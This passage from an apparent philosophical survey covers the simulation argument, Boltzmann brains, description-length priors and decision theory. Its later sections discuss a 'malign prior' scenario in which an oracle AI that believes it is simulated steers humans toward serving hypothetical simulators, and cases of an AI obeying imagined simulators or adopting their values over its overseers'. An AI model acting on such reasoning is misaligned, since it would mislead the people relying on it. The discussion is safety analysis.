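Bostrom assumes that simulated people can be conscious. He also assumes that a technologically mature civilisation could use a tiny part of its resources to run a huge number of ancestor simulations, which recreate the lives of people at an early stage of history like ours. *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith, 2022) sets out the estimates behind the second assumption. Simulating one human brain takes 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, and simulating all of human history takes 10^33 to 10^36 operations in total. A computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10^42 operations per second, enough to simulate that history at least a million times every second.

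Bostrom concludes that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our stage reach technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilisations devote a significant share of their resources to ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated.

He gets there with a formula for the fraction of such people who are simulated:

$$f_{sim}=\frac{f_p\,f_i\,N\,H}{f_p\,f_i\,N\,H+H}=\frac{f_p\,f_i\,N}{f_p\,f_i\,N+1}$$

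Here *f*ₚ is the fraction of civilisations that reach maturity, *f*ᵢ is the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations, *N* is the average number that each of them runs, and *H* is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it matures. Suppose that 1% of civilisations reach maturity, 1% of those want to run ancestor simulations, and each of these runs a million. Then *f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*N* is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100. There are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one, so the fraction who are simulated is 100/101, or about 99%. With a million simulations each, the fraction falls below one half only if fewer than one civilisation in a million both matures and wants to run them.

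*H* cancels only if the civilisations that run simulations have early populations about as large as everyone else's. Carlsmith gives a counterexample with two civilisations. One has 10 people in its early history and later runs 1,000 simulations of 10 people each. The other has a billion people and runs none. The formula gives a simulated fraction of 500/501, but the true figure is about 1 in 100,000. Bostrom and a co-author have proposed repairs, and the general point that most people like us are simulated if simulations are numerous enough doesn't depend on this formula.

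The last step uses Bostrom's indifference principle to turn the fraction into a probability. If a fraction *x* of people with human experiences are simulated, and we have no information suggesting that our experiences are more or less likely than others to be simulated, then our probability of being simulated should be *x*, which is 99% in the example. But statement 1 or 2 may be true instead, so the argument doesn't show that we are probably simulated. Bostrom at first suggested dividing one's confidence about equally among the three statements, and later put the probability that we are simulated at around 20%.

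The philosopher Brian Weatherson objects in *Are You a Sim?* that no such principle can hold for every property. An agent called Rat may know that very few people like spaghetti westerns and still be confident that she likes them, because she has information about her own tastes. Bostrom's proviso about information is meant to exclude cases like Rat's. Whether the principle applies to us then depends on what information we have about ourselves, and someone who can see the stars may think she has enough information that it doesn't apply to her.

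### Carlsmith's two kinds of argument

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of arguing that we may be simulated. A Type 1 argument starts from our ordinary scientific picture of the world, including estimates of computing power. Bostrom's paper reads most naturally as a Type 1 argument. A Type 2 argument makes no claim about what computers can do.

Type 1 arguments face an objection that philosophers call selective scepticism. Bostrom reduces the computation a simulation needs by leaving out most of the universe. The simulators can omit the inside of the Earth, simulate distant stars only roughly, and edit the brain of anyone who notices a mistake. So someone who concludes that she is in such a simulation must doubt that the stars are real. Yet her evidence for real stars is at least as good as her evidence about the speed of planet-sized computers. If she accepts that both are real, the stars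 are a strong reason to think that she isn't in a simulation that leaves most of the universe out.

Carlsmith also imagines an office worker whose government, always reliable so far, announces that it will one day run a billion ancestor simulations. It also says that historical details will be lost, so none of the simulated people will have the same books on their shelves as he does. If he believes the whole announcement, he can look at his books and be sure that he isn't simulated. He can reach Bostrom's conclusion only if he believes the part about the simulations but doubts the part about the books.

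A Type 1 argument also undermines its own evidence. Our knowledge of the limits of computers comes from physics tested in the world around us. If that world is a simulation, the computer running it is somewhere else, under laws we have never observed. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with someone who is 99% sure of Bostrom's estimates. If they are right, she gives a probability of one third to being simulated, and if they are wrong, she would be certain she was simulated. The probability that she is simulated and the estimates are right is 0.99 × 1/3 = 0.33, against 0.01 that she is simulated and they are wrong. So if she assumes she is simulated, she must be 97% sure (0.33/0.34) that she understands computers in a world she has never observed.

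The philosopher David Chalmers replies that Bostrom's argument works if our evidence about computers is sound, and that if the evidence is badly misleading, the most likely explanation is that we are simulated. Carlsmith doubts the second claim, because scientists can be wrong about the limits of computers without anybody having simulated them.

Carlsmith allows that defenders of Type 1 arguments may find answers, but thinks it better to stop relying on the estimates. A Type 2 argument needs a group of observers that meets three conditions:

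- The person knows that she belongs to the group.
- If she knew only this, and that a fraction *x* of the group was simulated, she would give a probability of *x* to being simulated.
- The rest of her evidence doesn't change that probability.

It follows that she can't give much probability to being an *unsimulated* member of a group whose members are almost all simulated. Suppose she gives a probability of 20% to being in a world with 999,999 simulated members for every unsimulated one. Then she can give a probability of at most one in five million to being in that world and unsimulated. The argument doesn't determine how likely such a world is.

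The third condition is the one worth questioning. Carlsmith defends it with a thought experiment about a scientist who has built a scanner in a white room. Pressing a button in the room will create a billion simulated people with exactly the experiences of whoever is standing there. When the scientist walks in, intending to press it, she would be rash to feel sure that she is the original, since a billion copies would feel equally sure and be wrong. Suppose the scanner has a small defect and can't copy the random specks of light in her vision. If this defect made her confident that she was the original, a note saying that the scanner had been repaired ought to remove that confidence, which seems absurd. An original is no more likely than a copy to see those specks, or to see the titles on the office worker's bookshelf.

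This argument is persuasive for anyone who thinks that our evidence consists only of our experiences. Some philosophers instead hold that a person who sees real stars has better evidence than a person who has the same experience in a simulation. Carlsmith grants that these philosophers can resist it, though even they would presumably lose confidence if they learned that aliens had put most human brains in vats.

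The Type 2 argument rules out a combination of beliefs without saying which of them to give up. Carlsmith gives examples of how someone might adjust, starting from a common-sense position:

| Position | We are simulated | Bostrom's computing estimates are right | The stars are real | Most people like us are simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the argument | about 0% | 99% | about 100% | 20% |
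| Apply the 20% to ourselves | 20% | 99% | 80% | 20% |
| Decide that simulations must be rare | about 0% | 99% | about 100% | about 0% |
| Doubt the computing estimates too | 36% | 80% | 64% | 16% |

All three revisions are consistent. Deciding that simulations must be rare is like the scientist concluding that the button will break because she is confident she is the original. Carlsmith doesn't choose among the revisions.

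Teruji Thomas, another philosopher, argues that we should be nearly certain we are simulated. Suppose that if we are unsimulated, it is 99 times likelier that there are no simulated people than that there are a billion for each unsimulated person. By the Type 2 argument, being simulated in the billion-to-one world is a billion times likelier than being unsimulated in it. That world has only a 1% chance if we are unsimulated, but it contains so many simulated people that being simulated in it is still 10 million times likelier than being unsimulated at all. Carlsmith answers that we need not keep the 99-to-1 ratio, which we set before thinking about simulations. We can lower the probability of the billion-to-one world instead. This reply refutes the claim that we *must* be nearly certain, but near-certainty remains one of the consistent positions.

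### Boltzmann brains

Cosmologists face a similar problem that involves no computers. In a large enough universe, particles moving at random will very occasionally come together as a working brain with false memories of a life on Earth. Such an observer is called a Boltzmann brain. Some models of the universe predict perhaps 10^100 times as many Boltzmann brains as brains that evolved on planets. Under those models, if we should expect to be typical of observers with experiences like ours, we should expect to be Boltzmann brains.

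Most Boltzmann brains would fall apart almost at once or find themselves surrounded by hot radiation, and neither happens to us. But a Boltzmann brain could also have false memories of having survived until now, so our memories of surviving are weaker evidence than they seem. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2025) points to a more careful objection by the physicist Sean Carroll, who calls theories that imply we are Boltzmann brains cognitively unstable. Such a theory also implies that our memories of the experiments supporting it are accidents, so we would have no reason to believe it.

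This is the self-undermining problem in an extreme form. A Boltzmann brain's beliefs about physics have no connection with the universe that produced it, whereas a simulated person's beliefs might have one, because people who simulate their own past would probably copy their own physical laws, at least roughly. Carroll's objection is therefore stronger against Boltzmann brains than against ancestor simulations. In both cases, it shows that we can't confidently conclude that we are such an observer from evidence that would be worthless if we were, but it doesn't prove that we aren't one.

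### Using the universal prior to locate oneself

Bostrom's indifference principle gives every observer in a group the same probability. Another approach gives more probability to observers who are easier to describe. Wei Dai proposed it on a mailing list in the late 1990s, though he has since rejected it. Its name, UDASSA, stands for the universal distribution (another name for the universal prior) plus the absolute self-selection assumption. On the usual version, the probability of being observer *i* in world *w* is

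$$P(w,i)\;\propto\;2^{-[\ell(w)+\ell(i\mid w)]}$$

where ℓ(*w*) is the length of a program for the world and ℓ(*i* | *w*) is the length of a pointer to the observer in it. The dispute about manipulators depended on a pointer to a camera, and here the pointer is to a person.

Differences in pointer length can reverse the result of counting people. In the numerical case above, there were 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. If pointers to simulated people are 10 bits longer than pointers to unsimulated people, each simulated person has 1/1,024 of the weight of an unsimulated one, and the probability of being simulated falls from 99% to about 9%. If they are 10 bits shorter, the probability rises to 99.999%.

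The approach can also handle infinitely many observers. They can't all have equal probability, because the total must be 1, but weights that shrink as pointers get longer can have a finite sum. Some supporters hope that the approach also deals with Boltzmann brains. Carlsmith compares this to a library that contains every possible book, with a copy of *Hamlet* on a pedestal. There is another copy on the shelves, but "the book on the pedestal" is a much shorter description than any directions through the shelves. Boltzmann brains that outnumber ordinary ones by 10^100 to 1 still have less total weight if their pointers are more than about 332 bits longer, since 2^332 is roughly 10^100.

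Carlsmith thinks the drawbacks outweigh these advantages. If identical men are in numbered rooms and the shortest pointer to each is his room number in binary, room 1 takes one digit and room 10 takes four (1010). Leaving aside the bits that mark where a number ends, the man in room 1 gets eight times the weight of the man in room 10, though nothing about the two men explains the difference. If only those two rooms are occupied, each man assigns a probability of 8/9 to being in room 1. If both are then offered a bet that pays $10 in room 1 and costs $50 in room 10, each calculates an expected gain of about $3.33 and accepts, and together they lose $40 every time.

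A defender can reply that real pointers won't use room numbers and that the differences between people will be smaller. But the approach was useful because of those differences. If they are small, a world with a trillion copies of us again gets nearly a trillion times the weight, much as it would if we simply counted copies. Carlsmith also finds it implausible in itself that each additional observer should matter less than the one before.

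A further practical difficulty is that nobody knows which pointers are shortest. They might depend on a person's position, on a large sign nearby or on something nobody has thought of, and the answer changes with the machine. The shortest program for someone's experiences might not even divide into a world and a pointer. Christiano once suggested that a computer two atoms thick should count as much as two computers one atom thick, because there are twice as many ways to point to it. If so, a simulated person should pay to be moved to thicker wires, although she would notice no difference. Carlsmith objects that this assumes pointers pick out atoms, when a shorter pointer might pick out whole computers. He finds the universal prior interesting as a prior, but feels he is making up the answers when he tries to apply it to such cases. The 9% and the 99.999% above are examples of this, since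 both came from an invented difference of 10 bits.

### Müller's algorithmic idealism

The physicist Markus Müller also starts from description length, but rejects the assumption that an observer has a location to find. In his view, physics should tell us what to expect to experience next, and a complete list of the facts about a world sometimes doesn't. A dying man may know exactly how a company will scan and simulate his brain, and still not know whether he will wake up in the simulation. Nobody watching from outside can find out, because either way the simulated man will say that he woke up.

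Müller postulates that an observer at a given moment is nothing more than a pattern of information, which he calls a self state. He also postulates that each possible next self state has the chance that a universal method of prediction would give it. In his simplest model, a self state is a string of bits, *x*, that grows by one bit at a time. The next bit is *b* with probability *M*(*b* | *x*), where *M* is Solomonoff's prior. After a million 1s in a row, for example, the chance that the next bit is a 0 is usually of the order of one in a million. Müller treats these probabilities as a law of nature that determines what will probably happen to the observer, whatever the observer believes.

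Something like an external world appears even though the postulates don't include one. Müller proves that, for any computable process, the observer's chances converge to those given by the process with probability at least 2^(−L), where L is the length of the process's description. An observer is therefore quite likely to end up with experiences that look as if a world with simple laws produced them.

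Suppose this apparent world contains an ordinary brain and 10^100 Boltzmann brains, all with the pattern that is you at this moment. According to Müller, you are the pattern, so it makes no sense to ask which brain you are, only what will happen next. Your memories are full of regularities, and a future that continues them takes much less information to describe than one that switches to a flash of radiation. You should therefore expect an ordinary day on Earth and never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are.

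The same reasoning leads Müller to reject Bostrom's last step. A large number of simulated copies doesn't make it likely that the Moon will vanish and a simulator's face appear in its place. Müller sees no difference between living in a world and living in a perfect simulation of it that nobody interferes with, so he doesn't claim that we are unsimulated. On his view, switching such a simulation off wouldn't harm the people in it, because their experiences would go on as before, though the computer's owner would no longer be able to observe them.

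This solves the Boltzmann brain problem by assuming what the problem put in doubt, since the second postulate makes it a law that regularities tend to continue. Someone who thinks observers are parts of a physical world will say that a Boltzmann brain soon dissolves, whatever result a good method of prediction would give. Müller has to reply that the dissolving brain no longer represents the observer. His proofs also cover only the simplest model, in which observers never forget anything, and he is still working on a better one.

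The theory does not remove the manipulators either. If programs containing them had most of the weight in the universal prior, on Müller's view they would affect what happens to us, not just what we predict. He counts a result as a prediction only if it holds for every choice of machine. The manipulators' share of the weight depends on the machine, so the theory may make no prediction about them.

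### Does the universal prior favour computationalism?

The reductio combines a prior that favours short descriptions with the view that minds are computations. A LessWrong post from November 2025, *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, asks whether the two are compatible (SI is Solomonoff induction, or prediction with the universal prior). It reconstructs an argument from a talk by the blogger cube_flipper, though the poster isn't persuaded.

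According to the argument, a model that predicts someone's experiences needs a theory of physics, a pointer to a region of space and time, and a rule for what it is like to be that region, which the post calls a phenomenal bridge. On what the post calls a physicalist theory, experience is a particular physical phenomenon, such as a pattern in the brain's electromagnetic field, and the bridge only has to pick out that phenomenon. A computationalist bridge has to identify which computation the physics is carrying out. In a computer, that could mean interpreting logic gates, then machine code, then one or more programming languages. If the two theories fit our experience equally well and the computationalist bridge is 20 bits longer, the universal prior makes the physicalist theory about a million times as probable.

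The layers are less of a problem than they seem, because a bridge wouldn't need a separate entry for each one if a single short rule determined which computations any physical system performs. The laws of motion, similarly, cover every machine without listing them. But nobody has found an agreed rule. The poster suspects a simple one exists, but admits it might be uncomputable, in which case no program could contain it. Even a short rule might take more bits than picking out a field.

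It is also hard to see what evidence could decide between the theories. Suppose surgeons altered a woman's brain so that its electromagnetic field changed but its computation didn't. She would say she felt the same as before, because the computation determines what she says. The poster would believe her. cube_flipper expects that her experience would change, and a physicalist can always say that the operation has left her mistaken about it.

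Replies to the post raise a more basic doubt about measuring bridges in bits. One commenter asks how to turn experience into data. A physicalist might record the movements of subatomic particles that a computationalist would leave out as irrelevant, and this choice could determine in advance which theory wins. Another reply suggests that if experience follows necessarily from the laws of physics, the bridge requires no extra bits, in which case neither theory is shorter.

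So critics can't assume that an agent with the universal prior would be a computationalist, although the argument doesn't refute computationalism. Such an agent might give the view a low probability until someone supplies a short rule for identifying computations.

### If computationalism is false

If only living brains have experiences, the fraction in Bostrom's third statement is zero, however many simulations run. Someone who is unsure whether only living brains have experiences should lower their probability of being simulated, but not to zero. In *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, a LessWrong contributor reports that their confidence in a form of computationalism has fallen from about 80% to about 30%. If someone has 30% confidence in computationalism, and would give a 20% probability to being simulated if it were true, their overall probability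 of being simulated should be 6%.

She might still be a living brain receiving false signals from a computer. But the simulators would then need a real brain for every person, so Bostrom's estimates of how little computing a simulation needs would no longer show that there are vast numbers of simulated people. The Boltzmann brain problem remains in full, because chance can assemble living tissue too. UDASSA could leave out the simulated people and still rank everyone else by the length of their pointers. We would have to reject Müller's theory, since it treats a person as a pattern that needs no brain.

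The argument about manipulators is untouched, since it never depended on anyone's having experiences.

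## Whether belief in simulators should change what one does

Expected utility depends on stakes as well as probabilities, so two people who agree that they are 99% likely to be simulated may choose differently because they care about different things. Whether belief in simulators should change our choices matters for the reductio, since a strange belief that left them all unchanged would be much easier to accept.

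### An oracle that suspects it is simulated

In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, David Matolcsi imagines that humanity has built a superintelligent oracle, an AI that answers questions and always tries to predict honestly. Neighbouring aliens are demanding territory. The humans ask the oracle how likely it is that their president will approve, in ten years, of how they handled the crisis if they go to war, and how likely if they give in. By any ordinary calculation, war is the better choice, because the humans would almost certainly win and the demands are burdensome and unjust.

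But the oracle also knows Bostrom's argument that most minds like it may be simulated. A simulation of the crisis need only contain the oracle and what it observes, so it would take little computing power, and there could be millions of simulated crises for every real one. A natural reason to run them would be to influence oracles in unsimulated worlds. The oracle works out what civilisations usually want and finds that the aliens' values are more common than humanity's. It therefore expects the simulators to show it a contented president if it recommends giving in and an unhappy one if it recommends war.

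Suppose the oracle is 99.9% sure that it is in such a simulation. In the unsimulated world, the president would approve with probability 90% after a war and 20% after giving in. The oracle's honest answers are then

$$P(\text{approve}\mid\text{war})=0.001\times0.9+0.999\times0=0.0009$$

$$P(\text{approve}\mid\text{give in})=0.001\times0.2+0.999\times1=0.9992$$

The humans hear 0.09% for war and 99.92% for giving in, and they hand over the planets. If they are not in a simulation, nobody intervenes to make the president happy.

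Matolcsi thinks this problem arises even without the universal prior. In Christiano's version, the simulators get their weight from short descriptions, and a single simulation in an easily described place might be enough. In Matolcsi's version, they get it by running many simulations, and their universe could be much like ours. The argument therefore doesn't depend on whether life can evolve inside a very short program, or on how anyone could compute an uncomputable prior. Matolcsi uses the prior only for infinite universes, which contain infinitely many real and simulated crises, so we need some system of weights to compare them.

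Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, supposes a one-in-a-billion chance that an advanced civilisation spends a billionth of its resources on simulating minds that believe they live at a turning point in their species' history, as we seem to. On average, that is 10^-18 of its resources. Eight billion human brains running on 20 watts each use about 4 × 10^-16 of the Sun's output. If the turning point lasts a thousand years, about a ten-millionth of the Sun's life, the real minds living through it use about 4 × 10^-23 of the Sun's total energy. If a simulated mind needs as much energy as a living one, and the civilisation captures most of its star's energy, the simulated minds outnumber the real ones by more than 20,000 to 1.

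This average is the right figure if one civilisation in a billion actually does this. If one in a billion is instead our probability that *any* civilisation does this at all, the conclusion follows only if we also give more probability to worlds that contain more observers like us. Matolcsi is sympathetic to that principle, but many philosophers reject it.

The oracle must also know what the simulators want. One commenter objected that they are as likely to want one thing as its opposite. For example, humans who had won the war might run simulations that reward oracles for recommending war. Matolcsi agrees that the oracle's guess about the aliens is speculative, but he thinks all simulators would like us to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators want and provides it. If he is right, not knowing their particular aims does not fully protect against their influence.

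### Probabilities and stakes

Matolcsi finds two mistakes in how the humans used the oracle. The smaller one is that the oracle had different evidence about its situation than the humans had about theirs. A farmer whose planet the aliens are taking over protests that nobody would simulate a poor man's whole life just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed, but it thinks nothing of him exists beyond the one sentence it has heard.

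The bigger mistake was to ask for probabilities at all. In the unsimulated world, the decision affects large parts of the universe. In a cheap simulation, it affects only the small part of the universe that the simulators have set aside for it. Suppose that winning the territory in the unsimulated world is worth a million units of utility, and that the simulators' reward for giving in is worth one unit:

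| | Unsimulated (0.1%) | Simulated (99.9%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the simulators and go to war | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Comply and give in | 0 | 1 | 0.999 |

Going to war is about a thousand times better, although the humans are almost certainly simulated and will almost certainly get nothing for it. In general, let *p* be the probability of being simulated, *R* the stakes in the unsimulated world and *S* the stakes in the simulation. Ignoring the simulators is better when

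$$(1-p)R>pS,\quad\text{or}\quad \frac{R}{S}>\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the example, the stakes differ by a factor of a million and the odds of being simulated are only 999 to 1. If the odds were 10 million to 1, complying would be better.

One commenter objected that expected values can't replace probabilities, because calculating an expected value requires the probabilities of worlds. Matolcsi replied that simulators can manipulate a person's probability of being in a particular place by making copies of her, but can't manipulate expected values in the same way. If there are *N* simulations for each unsimulated world, the odds of being simulated are *N* to 1, and ignoring the simulators is better when *R*, the stakes in the unsimulated world, is larger than *N* times *S*, the stakes in all the simulations together. If simulators replace each simulation with a thousand simulations a thousandth of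 the size, they greatly increase the probability of being simulated, but the total stakes in the simulations stay the same, provided that the stakes shrink with the size.

The simulators can still make complying the better choice by offering more. If their reward were worth 10,000 units instead of one, complying would have an expected utility of 9,990, about ten times that of war. Matolcsi acknowledges that some simulations may be very large, and that simulators with a huge universe could reward people outside the simulation. But he expects the unsimulated worlds to matter more overall, since the simulators' own universe must be larger than anything they run inside it. He would consider a large reward that is actually delivered a fair deal rather than manipulation, and thinks it should influence the decision.

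The result also depends on caring about the size of the stakes. A selfish person might value her own comfort equally in both worlds. Then *R* equals *S*, and she should comply if she is more likely than not to be simulated. Matolcsi says he has no good answer for her, though he suspects that ordinary selfishness stops making sense for someone with many copies. A cap on utility can have the same effect. If no outcome in the unsimulated world could matter more than 100 times as much as the simulators' reward, war would have an expected utility of at most 0.1, and complying would be better.

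Matolcsi believes that while he writes about simulations he is probably in a short one containing little more than himself at his desk, but his plans stay almost entirely the same. His reason for the belief is that few people think about simulations, and simulators may be especially interested in those who do. When he is on a beach, he puts the probability below 50%. He also thinks there is a decent chance that a message of thanks will appear in the sky when he finishes writing, just before the simulators switch him off. But he would refuse to bet a friend $100 that it will appear, because winnings are worthless to someone who is about to be switched off. One reader found his advice about expected value useful but still didn't expect to see anything supernatural, and thought that the post hadn't explained this away.

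### When the probability depends on what one values

By 2026 Matolcsi had stopped giving a probability of being simulated. He likes to define a probability as the odds at which he would be equally willing to bet either way, and he argues that for people with copies these odds depend on what they value. His example is the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once for heads and twice for tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. When she wakes, how probable should she think heads is?

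Suppose that at each waking she can choose between a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and a piece of chocolate with probability *p*. Her probability of heads is the *p* at which she doesn't mind which she gets. If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, she compares

$$\tfrac12=\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\,(2p)$$

and *p* is 1/3. If having the same experience twice is no better than having it once, she cares only about getting at least one chocolate. After tails, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)². She then compares

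$$\tfrac12=\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]$$

and *p* is about 0.382. The coin and her evidence are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how she values repeated experiences.

Matolcsi also tries bets whose prize is a happy planet far away, which avoids the problem with repeated chocolates. But if the bet is on whether we are simulated, it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it. He therefore asks only which action would be better, and mostly acts as if he were unsimulated. The difficulty with this bet shows that two people may disagree about the probability of being simulated without disagreeing about any fact. It doesn't prove that such a probability is meaningless, since someone could reject defining probability in terms of bets.

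His replacement appears in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, the last post in the same series. An agent chooses several ways to weight possible worlds and moments by how much it cares about them, and caps the utility available under each weighting. It then adds up the effects of its decision and of every decision elsewhere that must match it because the same reasoning produces both. If 2% of the agent's concern is for filling the universe with joy, an action that raises the filled share from 0.2% to 0.3% adds 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002 to the total.

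This is still a weighted sum of utilities, but the weights now measure concern instead of belief. Matolcsi can ignore a simulation that takes little computing power because little that he cares about depends on it, however many of his copies are in such simulations. He initially assigns only about 0.1% of his concern to worlds on the basis of their mathematical simplicity. But because his own world looks simple, he estimates that about 99% of what his decisions can achieve is in such worlds, though he admits that he made up these numbers. The drawback of this approach is that evidence can't correct anyone's choice of weights, even that of someone who cares mainly about dramatic worlds and therefore acts differently.

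### Choosing a rule for every copy

So far the agent has taken its probability of being simulated as given and asked which action is best. Under functional decision theory and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, the agent instead chooses one rule for all its instances, including copies in simulations and other agents' predictions of it. It then follows that rule even when breaking it would be better in the case at hand.

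Blackmail shows the difference. Suppose a blackmailer demands $100 to keep a secret whose publication would do $1,000 of damage. Making a threat costs him something, so he threatens only people he predicts will pay, and his predictions are right 99% of the time. Once someone has received the threat, paying is cheaper than refusing. But someone whose rule is to pay gets threatened 99% of the time and loses $99 on average, while someone whose rule is to refuse gets threatened 1% of the time and loses $10 on average.

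A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* applied this reasoning to simulators. They would simulate a person to manipulate her only if they expected the manipulation to work. Suppose they would run 999 simulations of anyone who would comply and none of anyone who wouldn't. Someone who judges each act separately may decide that she is 99.9% likely to be in one of the simulations, and so comply. If she instead follows a rule of ignoring simulators, they won't run those simulations, and she can be sure she isn't in one.

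This works only against simulators who want influence and can predict who will comply. People who simulate their ancestors out of curiosity would carry on regardless, but they aren't asking for anything. Refusing can also end badly when a prediction is wrong. The philosopher William MacAskill imagines a person who must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. A predictor, who is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, has put a bomb in Left if it predicted that she would take Right, and otherwise has left it empty. The best rule is to take Left, since this saves $100 at almost no risk. But someone who follows the rule while looking at a bomb in Left will burn to death to save $100. MacAskill considers this a reason to reject theories that tell her to follow the rule. Their defenders reply that people who follow it almost never see the bomb.

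Another commenter on Wyeth's post made a more basic objection. An agent can't choose a rule without some idea of its situation, which it gets by updating a prior. If the prior is malign, its influence will look like ordinary beliefs about the world. The agent may find that almost every available action suddenly seems likely to end in disaster, with no sign that a simulator is responsible. It can't dismiss its beliefs as the result of manipulation, since that would be another belief drawn from the same prior. The first commenter answered that the agent should re-estimate the probabilities for each rule it might adopt. The probability that simulators are manipulating it would then be zero under the rule of ignoring them. But he acknowledged that nobody has a formal account of how to do this.

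The second commenter seems right about agents that can't inspect their own predictions. The president in Matolcsi's story receives two numbers and can't tell that simulators account for them. A rule of ignoring simulators could help an agent that knows *why* it expects a disaster, but even that agent needs a prior to estimate how simulators would respond to its rule. If an AI has to learn its values by observing people, and its prior makes it believe that those people are characters invented by simulators, it may learn the simulators' values and pursue them, even if its decision theory is excellent.

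Simulators can also influence an agent that judges each act separately. In the same thread, a third commenter imagined an agent that believes 99.9% of its copies are in simulations where obedience brings an immense reward. It obeys because it expects the reward for itself, not because it wants to bargain with other universes. Wyeth replied that the agent will learn its mistake when the reward fails to arrive, though it may believe a false threat for longer, because an agent that obeys never finds out whether disobedience would be punished. The commenter answered that the damage may already be done by then, as with Christiano's agents. The commenter later agreed with Wyeth that this is unlikely to happen to a real AI, which would probably reason less rigidly and could revise its prior after thinking about cases like this one.

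### Kosoy's proposals

*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* proposes a field called metacosmology. Its researchers would ask which simple laws of physics produce intelligent life, what the resulting minds want, and how many resources their civilisations control. The answers would give a probability for each kind of simulator. At present, anyone who fills in a table like the one about the war has to guess these probabilities.

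Metacosmology, the study of possible simulators, could itself be dangerous, because learning what simulators would demand makes it possible to respond to their threats. Kosoy therefore thinks we would need to commit in advance to refusing blackmail. The danger from a superintelligent AI would likewise depend on how much it knew about metacosmology.

Kosoy also suggests using this knowledge to design an "atheist prior" for an AI, which would exclude hypotheses about simulators, but warns that this might be very difficult. A program may generate a universe that contains simulators even though nothing in its code refers to them. A designer would need a formal definition of a simulation that covered all of these programs but not our own universe, even if our descendants run simulations some day.

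Kosoy's other approach is to change what a hypothesis describes. She developed a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism with Alexander Appel, and Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, interviewed her about it. In the infra-Bayesian part, an agent that can't settle on one probability distribution keeps a whole set of them. It chooses the action whose expected utility is highest in the worst case:

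$$\max_a\;\min_{P\in C}\;E_P[U\mid a]$$

where *C* is the set of distributions and *a* is an action. In the table about the war, suppose the agent thinks that the probability of being simulated could be anything from 0 to 99.9%. The worst case for going to war is 99.9%, which gives an expected utility of 1,000. The worst case for complying is 0, which gives nothing. The agent goes to war. A set that included probabilities very close to 100% could make it comply.

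The physicalist part addresses the pointer, where Kosoy thinks simulators might save a hundred bits. Her agent's hypotheses describe the universe from outside, with no rule for translating physics into observations. Instead, the agent knows its own program and looks for places where the universe is running it. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers what its program would do on seeing one, for example whether it would raise its left or right hand. If the hypothesis implies that the physical world would look different depending on which hand the program raises, then according to that hypothesis the universe runs the program with a red room as its input.

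The number of copies makes no difference to this test. A universe that runs the program 80 times on the same input counts the same as a universe that runs it once, so the simulators would gain nothing by running millions of low-compute simulations. Kosoy also conjectures that such agents in the same universe would come to agree, because none of them treats its own viewpoint as special. An oracle of this kind would not believe itself simulated while the people around it had good reason to think otherwise.

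But the conjecture is unproven, and removing the pointer does not remove every advantage that simulators might have. If their universe has simpler laws than ours and runs the agent's program on the same inputs, a preference for simple hypotheses still favours their universe. Kosoy adds that some ordinary agents might discover physicalism for themselves, in which case building it in would matter less.

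### Whether every program is running

Dai and Wyeth disagreed in 2025 about a hypothesis that would make all these simulators real. A short program can run every other program by switching between them. It runs one step of the first program, then one step of each of the first two, then of the first three, and so on, so every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs. The hypothesis is that our universe is one of these computations. In a broader version, every mathematical structure exists and the simpler ones count for more.

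Dai thinks that even a superintelligence would have to give such hypotheses enough weight to consider them in its decisions. An infinite collection can be simpler than a single one of its members, as the list of all whole numbers is simpler than most very long numbers. Only a measure of simplicity that penalised size would avoid this, and our universe is so large that it doesn't look as if such a penalty applied to it. Dai also sees nothing in physics that a computer couldn't reproduce in principle.

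Wyeth replied that this reasoning is circular. The collection looks simple because Dai measures simplicity by the length of programs, which already treats the world as a computation. The prior's success at prediction is a reason to trust its predictions, but not to believe that a machine is really running all the programs. The collection also doesn't make what we see any simpler to explain, because if the laws of our universe take 400 bits to describe, picking our universe out of the collection takes about 400 bits too. Wyeth also doubts that we know our universe is computable, since we don't yet have a correct theory of everything, and data from an uncomputable process might look to us like ordinary coin flips.

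Even so, Wyeth put the probability of the hypothesis at about 33%. If the hypothesis is true, taking it seriously is not a mistake, so the probability that a superintelligence would recognise doing so as a mistake can be at most about 67%. Wyeth's estimate of this second probability was towards the upper end of the range from 0 to 67%. Dai asked why it was so high when no observation seems able to rule out the hypothesis and nobody has a philosophical argument against it. Wyeth suggested that a superintelligence might find such an argument, or might rule out all the simple programs that could be producing our universe, but moved slightly towards Dai's view.

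Assigning a 33% probability to every program running does not mean assigning a 33% probability to simulators manipulating us. The program that runs the others has no aims, so we would gain nothing by obeying it. Some of the universes it runs would contain simulators, but many others would contain people like us whom nobody had simulated. The effect on our decisions would depend on how much weight each group received. Wyeth thought it hard to say whether the existence of such a collection of universes should affect our decisions, and expected the answer to depend on which collection it was.

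## Tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

In Matolcsi's story about the alien demands, war was the better choice even though the oracle was 99.9% sure that the crisis was simulated, because a million times as much was at stake if it was real. Many people would accept that answer. But if utility is unbounded, the stakes can always be large enough for the same calculation to apply at a probability of one in a trillion or one in 10^100. An agent's choices may then depend entirely on a hypothesis that it regards as almost certainly false, which is the second branch of premise 5.

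### Pascal's mugging

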